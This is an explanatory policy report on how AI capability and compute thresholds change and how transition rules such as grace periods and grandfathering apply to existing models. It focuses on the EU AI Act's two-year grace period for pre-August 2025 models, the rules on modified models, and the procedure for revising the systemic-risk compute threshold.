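# Grandfathering, grace periods and notice when AI capability thresholds change

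## What can happen to existing systems when a threshold moves

Laws on advanced AI usually apply only to systems above a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value of some quantity gets more regulatory scrutiny than those who do not. Regulators used thresholds long before AI. Under US labour law, for example, a business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue falls below the "enterprise coverage" threshold and is exempt from the record-keeping duties of the Fair Labor Standards Act. Legislators set thresholds to keep burdens in proportion to risk and to spare small firms duties they lack the resources to meet.

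AI thresholds are most often set in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The best-known is in the EU's AI Act. If training a general-purpose model, meaning one that can competently do a wide range of tasks, took more than 10^25 FLOP, regulators presume that the model poses systemic risk and extra duties apply. Other thresholds are amounts of money, such as the $100 million training cost in California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. A threshold can also be based on a model's measured abilities.

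Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine further with capability tests. One of their reasons, which is also important to anyone who later changes the rule, is that a developer usually knows before training starts how much compute the run will use, but can test a model's capabilities only during and after development. A developer can therefore plan around a compute threshold, but may not learn which side of a capability threshold a model is on until the model is finished.

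### Why regulators revise thresholds

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability each year. Estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (2026) range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction a year. Even at the slow end, a level of ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach this year takes about 3 × 10^25 next year and little more than 10^25 the year after. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP therefore stops covering that level of ability within a year, and a regulator who wants to keep covering it has to lower the threshold.

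Developers can also make a model more capable without much more training compute. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a narrower purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A model can also do better by using more compute while it works on an answer, and none of the training-compute regimes surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) imposes any duty based on that compute.

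Growth in the field, by contrast, is a reason to raise thresholds. The median projection in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10^26, with more models added each year than the year before. A rule that first covered a handful of leading developers would then also cover smaller firms, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that some of them might be unable to comply. Heim and Koessler add that regulators set the first thresholds cautiously, under great uncertainty, and can be expected to raise them as they learn which models are harmless.

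More efficient algorithms can create reasons both for and against lowering a threshold. They let a capable model fall below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. But they also put that capability within reach of start-ups and university groups, so a regulator who keeps lowering the threshold to match would supervise more and more small developers. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast the threshold needs to fall, since society may meanwhile get better at handling models of a given capability.

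When a law sets a threshold for ability, a model can cross it because the measurement changes, even if the law and the model stay the same. The most common measure is the time horizon, introduced by the research non-profit METR. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines it as the length of the software tasks, timed on human professionals, that an AI completes with 50% probability. GPT-4's is about 4 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of test tasks from 170 to 228 and moved to new testing software. GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models themselves had not changed. If a law had set its threshold at three hours, GPT-5 would have become subject to it that day.

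Smaller measurement choices can also change which systems a threshold covers. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, lowering the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In the same analysis, leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7. The choice of success rate has an even larger effect. In METR's model, the horizon at 80% success equals the horizon at 50% multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β), where β measures how steeply an AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.6, moving from 50% to 80% success reduces the horizon from about 12 hours to little more than one. If a law named a time horizon but no success rate, the horizon used to decide whether it covered a system could therefore differ by a factor of ten.

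Threshold changes that look equal in size also differ in their effects. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AIs. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in task length. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's update for the last quarter of the year, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities of this kind are also getting harder to measure.

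Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that regulators review thresholds at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler recommend a review at least every couple of months. Heim and Koessler also describe a threshold that would adjust automatically, for instance one always set at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model to date. Under such a rule, a model could drop out of regulation because a rival had trained a bigger one, without anyone deciding that it should.

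### Three models and a moving line

Suppose a law imposes duties, such as safety tests and incident reports, on every model with a time horizon above 40 hours at 50% success. That is one working week, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that leading models are now at about that level. Suppose also that three models are already on the market, with horizons of 10, 30 and 60 hours. All the numbers and dates in this example are illustrative.

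| Model | Line at 40 hours | Line lowered to 20 hours | Line raised to 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | outside the rule | outside the rule | outside the rule |
| 30 hours | outside the rule | under the rule | outside the rule |
| 60 hours | under the rule | under the rule | outside the rule |

Lowering the threshold to 20 hours brings in the 30-hour model, whose developer has broken no rule and may have set prices and signed contracts assuming that none applied. Raising it to 80 hours exempts the 60-hour model. Firms rarely object to that, but it raises questions too, such as whether the developer may stop testing the same day and whether it must still report last month's incident to the regulator.

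The horizons are estimates, though the table treats them as exact. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human timings as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Errors up to that size could put the 30-hour model anywhere from 13 to 69 hours, on either side of both the 20-hour and 40-hour lines.

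If the legislature announces the 20-hour threshold on 1 July and applies it from 1 January, the transition rule determines what happens to the 30-hour model.

Under full retroactive application, the duties apply to an existing model from 1 January, just as they do to a new one. The developer must have finished the tests by then or take the model off the market. The word "retroactive" can mislead here, because nobody punishes the developer for having sold an untested model in December. Some laws do impose liability for past conduct. *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (Huber 2011) gives the example of the US Superfund law, which made firms liable for cleaning up waste sites even though their dumping had often been legal at the time.

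With a one-year grace period, new models above 20 hours must comply from 1 January, and the existing 30-hour model has until the following 1 January to comply or leave the market.

Grandfathering exempts the 30-hour model indefinitely, or until its developer changes it. A rival developer that releases an equally capable model in February must meet all the duties from the first day, so two models with the same measured ability face different legal requirements for as long as the older one stays in use.

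### The terms

A grace period is a limited time in which existing systems need not yet meet a new rule. Grandfathering exempts things that existed before a given date, either permanently or until they change. The term comes from the late 1800s, when Southern US states waived strict voting requirements for the descendants of men who had voted before 1867, which let poor white men vote and kept Black men from voting (Diversity Style Guide, *grandfather in, grandfather clause*). Some lawyers now prefer "legacy clauses", the term used in Inaraja Vera (2024), an article on transition relief in water and climate law.

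Lead time is the time between the announcement of a rule and the date from which people must obey it, which in the example is the six months from July to January. An enforcement delay comes later, when the rule already applies but the regulator cannot yet penalise breaches. The 30-hour model's developer breaks the law if it skips the tests during an enforcement delay, but not during a grace period.

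A savings clause is narrower than either. It lets transactions already under way finish under the old rule. For example, a shipment of chips already at sea when an export control takes effect can still be delivered, but later shipments are subject to the control.

The cut-off date separates existing systems from new ones. For general-purpose models, the EU chose 2 August 2025. The cut-off need not be the day the rule starts to apply. If it is 1 July, the day of the announcement, a developer with a 35-hour model almost ready gains nothing by hurrying. If it is 1 January, the developer has six months to release the model under the old rule. When customers rush to buy equipment before a rule changes, this is called pre-buying.

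### Four choices in every transition rule

A transition rule determines, on purpose or by default, what is exempt, which event makes something count as already existing, how long the exemption lasts, and what ends it early.

The exemption can attach to a model, a version of a model, a company or a single shipment. For example, the developer might fine-tune the 30-hour model and produce a version that measures 45 hours. If the exemption belongs to the version, all the duties apply to the new one. If it belongs to the model, the update may inherit the exemption, and a test based on compute would seldom detect the change because fine-tuning uses so little. A company-wide exemption is the broadest because it also covers future models. Huber warns that generous relief of any kind can favour incumbents and create barriers to new entrants that are hard to remove.

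Whether a model counts as existing also depends on which event the cut-off date refers to. This could be the start of training, release, sale or export, and these can be months apart. If a developer began training a model in March and released it in September, a cut-off of 1 July would make the model "existing" under a rule based on the start of training and "new" under a rule based on release. A model that a company uses only internally has no release date, so its status under a rule based on release is unclear.

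In environmental law, relief for existing equipment can last for a fixed period or for as long as the equipment works. The owner of an old lawnmower may keep running it until it breaks down, however strict the emission standards for new ones become. Owners of underground fuel tanks already in use by 8 May 1986 had until 22 December 1998 to upgrade or close them, and after that faced fines of up to $11,000 a day. Even so, federal auditors later estimated that more than a quarter of tanks did not comply with the regulations. Legislators can also extend deadlines, as Congress did in 1987 when it moved a 1983 deadline in the Clean Water Act to 1989. Huber notes that selective enforcement can also give existing firms relief under a law that treats everyone alike on paper.

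One statute can allow different amounts of time for different duties. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised liability for spills immediately but phased in the double-hull requirement for existing ships. Huber finds that duties to report information usually apply to everyone without delay, and he describes them as comparatively cheap to meet. An AI law could likewise require incident reports on the 30-hour model immediately and safety tests a year later.

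An exemption can also end early if a trigger event occurs. Since 1987 Berkeley has required energy and water improvements in existing homes, but only when the owner sells, transfers or substantially renovates. Huber criticizes such triggers because the owner controls them and so has a reason to delay them indefinitely and dispute what counts. By the same logic, the developer of an exempt model might leave a known fault alone if fixing it would create a "new" version and end the exemption.

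An exemption can instead end when officials make a decision. US hazardous-waste sites kept a looser "interim status" until the Environmental Protection Agency ruled on their permit applications, but thousands applied, and the backlog kept the looser standard in force for years. For an AI model, the exemption might end after a substantial update, a serious incident, or a new measurement that puts the model above some higher line. If it depends on a new measurement, the earlier points about changing measurements also apply to the exemption.

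## The EU's two-year grace period for models released before August 2025

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. By then companies were already selling many such models in Europe. *Article 111(3)* requires providers that placed a general-purpose model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 to take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2027, so these models get a two-year grace period but are not grandfathered.

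The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used in training. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of systemic-risk models have further duties, including notifying regulators, testing the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties, but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

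The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page for companies, gives three dates that affect older and newer models differently.

| From | Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 | Models placed on the EU market later |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | No duties yet | Duties apply |
| 2 August 2026 | No duties yet | Duties apply, and regulators can impose fines |
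| 2 August 2027 | Duties apply, and regulators can impose fines | No change |

The grace period covers only models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, so a model released on that day gets no extra time. A developer that released a model one day earlier got two years without duties. The difference in exposure to fines is only one year, because nobody could be fined over a new model until August 2026.

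### A year of duties without fines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission would handle the first year. The Commission, the EU's executive body, approved them on 18 July 2025, fifteen days before the rules began to apply. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

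New models got an enforcement delay, while legacy models got a grace period. The Commission stressed that the duties on new models applied from the first day. A company that had trained, was training or was planning a systemic-risk model for release after 2 August 2025 had two weeks to notify the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. Officials could also decide from that date which models posed systemic risk, but they could not yet order companies to act or fine them for failing to do so.

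The Commission also promised leniency during the year, much of it to companies that signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document describing measures that meet the Act's duties. According to its *General FAQ*, the AI Office would treat a signatory that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. In its guidelines, the Commission promised particular consideration for companies that had not placed a systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025. This promise helped newcomers, whereas transition relief usually favours established firms, as Huber warned.

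The fines that became possible in August 2026 can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while the maximum for any company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million. The Commission wrote that it would fine providers who were "not fully compliant on that date". This suggests, but does not guarantee, that a company could break the rules in the first year, comply by August 2026 and pay nothing.

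The enforcement delay applies only to the regulator. In *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), the law firm Simmons & Simmons warned that private parties could sue from August 2025, a year before the Commission could act, over new models that broke the rules.

*EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes an AI Office official who said in March 2026 that some smaller providers had been forthcoming during the grace period, but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including through the mandatory summary of training data. This is one official's impression. In a later answer, the European Commission sounded more satisfied, saying that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and that the AI Office had held technical compliance talks with them during the year. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can sign a code and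 attend meetings while delaying the publication of anything its critics or competitors could use.

### What counts as placing a model on the market

A model gets the two extra years if its provider placed it on the market before August 2025. The Act defines this as first making the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the provider charges for it. According to the European Commission, a provider can do this, for example, by uploading the model to a public repository, copying it onto a customer's own servers, building it into a chatbot or phone app, or offering it through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

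Only the first of these events matters. If a developer opened an API in July 2025 and launched a consumer app in October, the model is a legacy model in both forms. A paid preview for a few business customers in July seems to have the same effect, although the Commission calls for case-by-case assessment and does not discuss previews.

A model released only outside the EU before August 2025 does not qualify for the grace period. Suppose a US developer releases a model only in the United States in June 2025, and in October a customer builds it into a product and sells that product in Germany. The Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market in October, so the duties apply immediately. The US developer is the provider unless it clearly excluded the EU from distribution and use. If it did, the customer becomes the provider and takes on the duties.

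In the last example on the Commission's list, a model that a company has not offered to anyone still counts as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house falls outside the Act. A company that was already using a model this way in May 2025 could also use the rule to argue that it counts as a legacy model, even if its public launch came in 2026. The evidence of that earlier use would mostly be in the company's own records.

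### Old training data

Some duties are hard to meet for a model that already exists. A company can write documentation later, but if it trained the model on a website's content against the owner's request, it cannot easily undo that. If the law required it to, the company would have to retrain the model without that content or use "unlearning", which means altering a trained model to remove the influence of particular data.

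The Commission does not require providers of legacy models to retrain or unlearn where this is impossible for past actions, where some of the information about the training data is missing, or where recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. In return, the provider must use its copyright policy and training summary to disclose and justify each such gap. The law firm Orrick compared the draft with the final version in *EU Commission* (2025) and found the final version more explicit about what legacy providers must and need not do.

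The official template for the summary requires a provider to list the top 10% of the internet domains it collected data from, ranked by the amount of content taken (see the law firm Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?*). A developer that copied much of the web in 2022 and kept no record by domain cannot produce that list, but it can state in 2027 that the records do not exist and explain why.

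The grace period expires in August 2027, but a provider that has properly justified a gap in its training records need not fill it after that date, so the temporary rule includes a small amount of permanent grandfathering. The provider makes the first judgement about what counts as disproportionate, and the AI Office can dispute it only afterwards. The relief covers only training data, so a legacy systemic-risk model will need the same safety tests, incident reports and security as a new one.

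### When an updated model becomes a new one

Developers keep changing models after release, but Article 111(3) does not mention updates. The grace period would be nearly useless if every update created a new model, but without some limit a developer could keep the 2027 deadline for a system that had little in common with the one it released in 2025. The guidelines contain two tests, and which one applies depends on who makes the change.

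The European Commission considers that a model's life begins at the start of the "large pre-training run". Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a very large body of data. The Commission treats everything the original provider does to the model after that point, before or after release, as part of the same model, so the provider creates a new model only by carrying out a new large pre-training run.

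A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission expects a change of that size to significantly alter the model's abilities or risks. It chose a fraction rather than a fixed number of FLOP because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute.

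If a developer trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and released it in the EU in June 2025, the model's one-third line would be about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The figures below are illustrative.

| Who acts, in 2026 | What they do | Compute used | Share of original | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Further training of the same model | 1.5 × 10^25 | 75% | Same model, duties from August 2027 |
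| Original developer | New pre-training run for a small model | 10^24 | 5% | New model, duties at release |
| Another company | Fine-tuning | 10^23 | 0.5% | No provider duties for that company |
| Another company | Extensive further training | 8 × 10^24 | 40% | That company becomes a provider, apparently with duties at release |

The model in the top row was trained with fifteen times as much compute as the one in the row below it and is probably far more capable, yet only the smaller model has to comply at once. In the bottom row, an outsider further trains a systemic-risk model, doing about half as much training as the original developer did. The outsider becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model, because the Commission presumes that the modified model still has the most advanced capabilities. The outsider's documentation and training summary need to cover only the modification.

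An outsider often does not know how much compute was used to train the original model. If it cannot find out or estimate the figure, the Commission uses the legal threshold for that type of model instead. For systemic-risk models, the limit is then a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model in the table is therefore below the one-third limit if it knows the original figure (it used 20% of that amount) and above the limit if it does not.

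The effect is greater for models below the systemic-risk threshold, where the substitute is a third of 10^23 FLOP. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a company that knows this can use up to 3 × 10^24 to modify it before becoming a provider, while one that doesn't can use only about 3.3 × 10^22, a ninetieth as much. A developer that publishes its compute figure therefore gives its customers much more freedom to modify the model. The limit is still imprecise, because the Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are off by as much as 30%.

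The Commission says that few modifications currently reach one third, and that it wrote the rule mainly for the future, when companies may spend more on modifying models. It does not fully settle who has made a modification when, for example, a retailer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API. The developer still holds the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, so the change may count as the developer's own.

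### Competing readings of the rule

Before the guidelines came out, Simmons & Simmons argued that every modified version of a legacy model should inherit its grace period, whoever made the changes and however large they were. The firm thought it absurd for a small adjustment to a few parameters to trigger duties that did not yet apply to the original model. It also doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between small and large changes. It added that a company cannot usefully document its changes to a model's design if nobody has yet had to document the design itself. It expected most of that burden to fall on smaller companies that adapt other companies' models.

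The one-third rule addresses the complaint about small changes, since ordinary fine-tuning no longer makes anyone a provider. Companies above the threshold must still document their changes to a model whose own documentation may not exist until August 2027, though the Commission has reduced the task by limiting it to the modification. But the firm's solution would have created a much larger loophole. A company could have taken a 2025 model trained with 10^24 FLOP, trained it further in 2026 with ten times as much compute, and claimed the original model's release date.

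In August 2025, Clifford Chance read the Commission's guidelines as treating changes to a legacy model differently depending on who makes them. In its view, the rules should apply to another company that significantly changes a legacy model after 2 August 2025, although it noted that the Commission seems to avoid calling the result a new model. For the original provider, it found support for the argument that updated models keep the grace period unless the update involves a new large pre-training run. The firm did not treat the point as settled and recommended that companies weigh all the available documents.

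It also reported that earlier working documents had applied the one-third test to the original provider. That would have made the 75% update in the table a distinct model. The final version is more lenient toward the developers of existing models than toward others who build on them.

The Commission defines a model's life broadly because a provider of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce the model's risks continuously. If each update were a separate model, the provider could treat its duties as finished at each release. The broad definition extends regulation to every later version of a new model, but it also extends the exemption to every later version of a legacy model, at least until August 2027. The argument for treating outsiders differently is also weaker for legacy models. The Commission says that the original provider cannot foresee in its risk assessment what others will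 do to its model, but a legacy provider does not yet have to make a risk assessment.

After quoting the 2027 deadline, the Commission adds an ambiguous sentence: "This covers such models throughout their entire lifecycle." If "this" refers to the extra time, a version released in 2026 has until August 2027. If it refers to the duty to comply, the sentence means only that providers will have to document later versions too, and their status before 2027 remains open. The extra-time reading fits better with the rest of the guidelines, but no court has ruled on it yet.

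Several practical cases are also unresolved:

- **More pre-training on old weights.** The Commission gives no minimum size for a "large" run. If a developer continues pre-training an existing model on a huge amount of new data, it could describe this as later development of the same model, while a regulator could call it a new foundation.
- **Distillation**, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The Commission mentions it as a technique that makes models hard to separate, but does not say whether the smaller model inherits the larger one's date.
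- **A legacy model that grows past 10^25 FLOP.** If a model had 8 × 10^24 at release and its developer adds 4 × 10^24 in 2026, the total passes the systemic-risk threshold. The grace period appears to postpone the duty to notify the Commission as well, but the guidelines do not address the case directly.
- **Repeated changes by outsiders.** Two modifications of 20% each add up to more than a third. It is not clear whether the Commission would add them together.

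### Did companies hurry to release before the date?

Developers had known the cut-off date for a year. If many brought releases forward to beat it, releases should be unusually frequent in the weeks before 2 August 2025 and rarer afterwards. The table lists fourteen well-known releases from June to September 2025, with their announcement dates.

| Date in 2025 | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | OpenAI | o3-pro |
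| 10 June | Mistral | Magistral |
| 9 July | xAI | Grok 4 |
| 11 July | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 |
| 22 July | Alibaba | Qwen3-Coder |
| 28 July | Z.ai | GLM-4.5 |
| 1 August | Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
| 5 August | OpenAI | gpt-oss |
| 5 August | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 7 August | OpenAI | GPT-5 |
| 21 August | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| 19 September | xAI | Grok 4 Fast |
| 29 September | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
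| 29 September | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |

Of fourteen prominent releases, seven came before the date and seven after it, including three in the two weeks before and three in the two weeks after. There is no sign of a rush to release beforehand, but the list is not a full count, and a different selection could shift the totals by several in either direction.

At least six of the fourteen releases were built on models that were already available. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 was an upgrade of Claude Opus 4, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released one day before the cut-off, was a variant of a model that Google had offered for months. On the reading of the guidelines that favours developers, these keep the earlier model's date, so their own release dates do not matter. That leaves eight releases that could show a rush to beat the cut-off, four before it and four after. If each were equally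 likely to fall on either side, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would still happen by chance about 7% of the time, so a count this small could detect only a very strong rush.

The table gives announcement dates, but the law is based on when a model first became available in the EU, which can be later. The table also doesn't show whether a developer had always planned a July release or hurried out a model it would otherwise have released in late August. Comparing the same months in other years would help account for seasonal patterns, but establishing a motive would require internal planning documents or a company's own account of its timing.

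GPT-5 is the most informative case. OpenAI released the model, its most important of the year, five days after the cut-off. If two extra years to comply had been worth much to the company, it would have had a strong reason to launch a week sooner. The model may not have been ready, or it may rest on an older pre-training run, in which case OpenAI could claim legacy status for it anyway.

The extra time may have been worth little to a large developer. The Commission allows a company to apply one copyright policy, and sometimes the same risk measures, to all its models. A company that planned to release any new model after August 2025 therefore had to do most of the compliance work anyway, and exempting one older model saved only part of the cost. Regulators also could not fine anyone in the first year. The permanent relief for old training data was a better reason to release a model before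 the cut-off, especially for a developer with poor records. But the Commission published its final terms only fifteen days before that date, which left enough time to bring forward the launch of a finished model but not to finish developing one.

### Legacy models in late 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems, but it did not change the deadline for legacy general-purpose models. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, still gives the date as 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* say the Act "will apply from" that date to models placed on the market before August 2025. On that wording, providers of legacy models have no obligations before then, whereas the statute's instruction to take the necessary steps by 2027 at least implies that they are preparing.

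The grace period covers every duty equally. If a legacy systemic-risk model caused a serious incident in March 2027, its provider would apparently have no duty under these rules to report it. In US environmental law, by contrast, Huber found that reporting duties usually applied at once.

Regulators have meanwhile begun to use their powers over newer models. Stan (2026) reported the change on 3 August 2026 in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, with a headline that the grace period was over. The enforcement delay had ended, but legacy models still had extra time. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* a shift from a very cooperative approach to an expectation that companies had used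 the time to prepare. The AI Office asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their safety duties. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The grace period applies to individual models rather than to their providers. A large developer usually has both legacy and newer models, so it must already run the required processes for the newer ones while the older ones remain exempt. The grace period makes the most difference for developers that released a model before August 2025 and have trained nothing new since, because they have had no regulatory reason to prepare until now.

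Those developers will have limited guidance to follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission has not yet asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for general-purpose models. The Commission points providers to the Code of Practice instead, but following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as following an official standard would. The AI Office still prefers talks to penalties and, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, expects to use its formal powers when voluntary discussions prove insufficient. In early December 2026, legacy providers had eight months left to start those discussions.

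## Revising the EU's compute threshold for systemic-risk models

The 2027 deadline for legacy models is fixed, but the compute threshold used to identify the models with the heaviest duties can change. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the AI Act's classification rules as they stood on 27 July 2026. Under these rules, a general-purpose model has systemic-risk status if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its abilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its provider has to show that it is an exception.

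Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change the threshold by delegated act when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". A delegated act is a rule that the Commission adopts under a power that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have given it and can revoke. The Commission judges when a change is necessary. The EU set no review date, whereas California's law provides for a yearly review of its threshold.

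On the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, legislators describe the compute threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient, and supplemented with benchmarks of ability. They do not specify whether it should go up or down. The Commission wrote in its guidelines that the Act's term "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level and that it expects the level to change as capabilities increase. Lowering the threshold would make sense if the aim were instead to keep covering a fixed level of ability.

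That reading favours raising the threshold. When the largest training run takes 10^26 FLOP, a threshold of 10^25 covers models trained with as little as a tenth of that compute. When the largest takes 10^27, it covers models trained with as little as a hundredth, and few of those are likely to be among the most advanced. Better algorithms change this comparison little if the leading developers also use them. The Commission can cover an unusually efficient small model by individual decision.

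### The steps and the notice they give

The European Commission's *Article 97* page describes the procedure. The Commission must first consult experts chosen by the member states, though the AI Act sets no length for this consultation. Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, it notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. Either can object within three months or extend that period by another three. If both tell the Commission early that they will not object, the act can take effect sooner. Parliament and the Council can block the act but cannot amend it.

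EU governments can delay a delegated act more easily than they can block it. According to a Council of the European Union note on a different delegated act, objecting required a qualified majority, which counts population as well as countries, while extending the objection period required only a simple majority, or 14 of the 27 member states. That act was to enter into force on the twentieth day after publication, a common interval in EU law.

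The table applies the same interval to a hypothetical act that the Commission adopts on 1 February 2027 and publishes a week after the objection period ends.

| What Parliament and the Council do | Objection period ends | New threshold takes effect | Notice from adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clear the act after four weeks | 1 March | 28 March | 55 days |
| Neither responds | 1 May | 28 May | 116 days |
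| One of them extends the period, and neither objects | 1 August | 28 August | 208 days |

Developers would get a little under four months' notice unless the Parliament and the Council cleared the delegated act early. If both cleared it within days, notice could fall to about three weeks. The Commission could also shorten or lengthen the notice by choosing a starting date before or after the twentieth day following publication. By comparison, developers had a year between the AI Act's entry into force and the first duties for general-purpose models.

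Developers would probably hear of a change before the Commission adopted it, because national experts see the plans first. But developers could not safely start complying with a new number then, since it might change before adoption, and Parliament or the Council could still block it afterwards.

The Commission's power to change the threshold lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and is extended automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension. Either can also revoke the power at any time, but revocation would not undo a threshold change already in force.

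### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

A provider has to work out for itself whether its model is above the threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the requirement, or of learning that the model will meet it. The deadline can fall long before release, because the Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run starts and to notify within two weeks if the estimate is above 10^25. If the estimate is below, the developer must keep tracking compute for as long as the model exists, because later training could raise the total above the threshold. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the developer made it.

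A provider can argue with its notification that its model is an exception. The easiest argument is that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and wants benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. It also advises providers to describe the model's size, data and training methods. It considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider has a stronger case at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP than at 9 × 10^25. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because in its view the risks still exist and the provider must keep managing them.

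A provider that contests the presumption must still comply with the extra duties while it waits for the Commission's answer, and neither the Act nor the guidelines set a deadline for that answer. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the date the model met the requirement. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day it tells the provider. After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, as they might after a long further round of training.

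The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific advisory panel. It considers criteria such as the size of the training data, the number of users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. The duties begin as soon as the Commission informs the provider. After six months, the provider can request a reassessment if it has objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

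This right to reassessment covers only models that the Commission designated under these criteria. If a model got its status by exceeding 10^25 FLOP, its provider can present arguments against that status with the notification. If those arguments fail, Article 52 gives the provider no later chance to try again, even if the model is far behind the leading ones three years later.

### Existing models when the number changes

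The Act's articles on classification, procedure and delegated acts do not cover models whose status would change because the threshold moved. Article 111, which lists the Act's transition rules, does not cover them either, because each of its rules depends on a calendar date. The EU amended that list in 2026 and added another dated rule, but none for a new threshold. The effect of a threshold change therefore depends on whether a model's status follows the current threshold or stays as it was when the provider first assessed the model.

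Suppose the Commission raises the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, and a model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Now suppose the Commission instead lowers the threshold to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Both models came out after August 2025, so neither is a legacy model.

| Change | Status follows the current threshold | Status stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Model at 3 × 10^25, threshold raised to 10^26 | Presumption ends, and the extra duties probably end with it | Extra duties continue |
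| Model at 5 × 10^24, threshold lowered to 3 × 10^24 | Provider must notify within two weeks and meet the extra duties | No extra duties |

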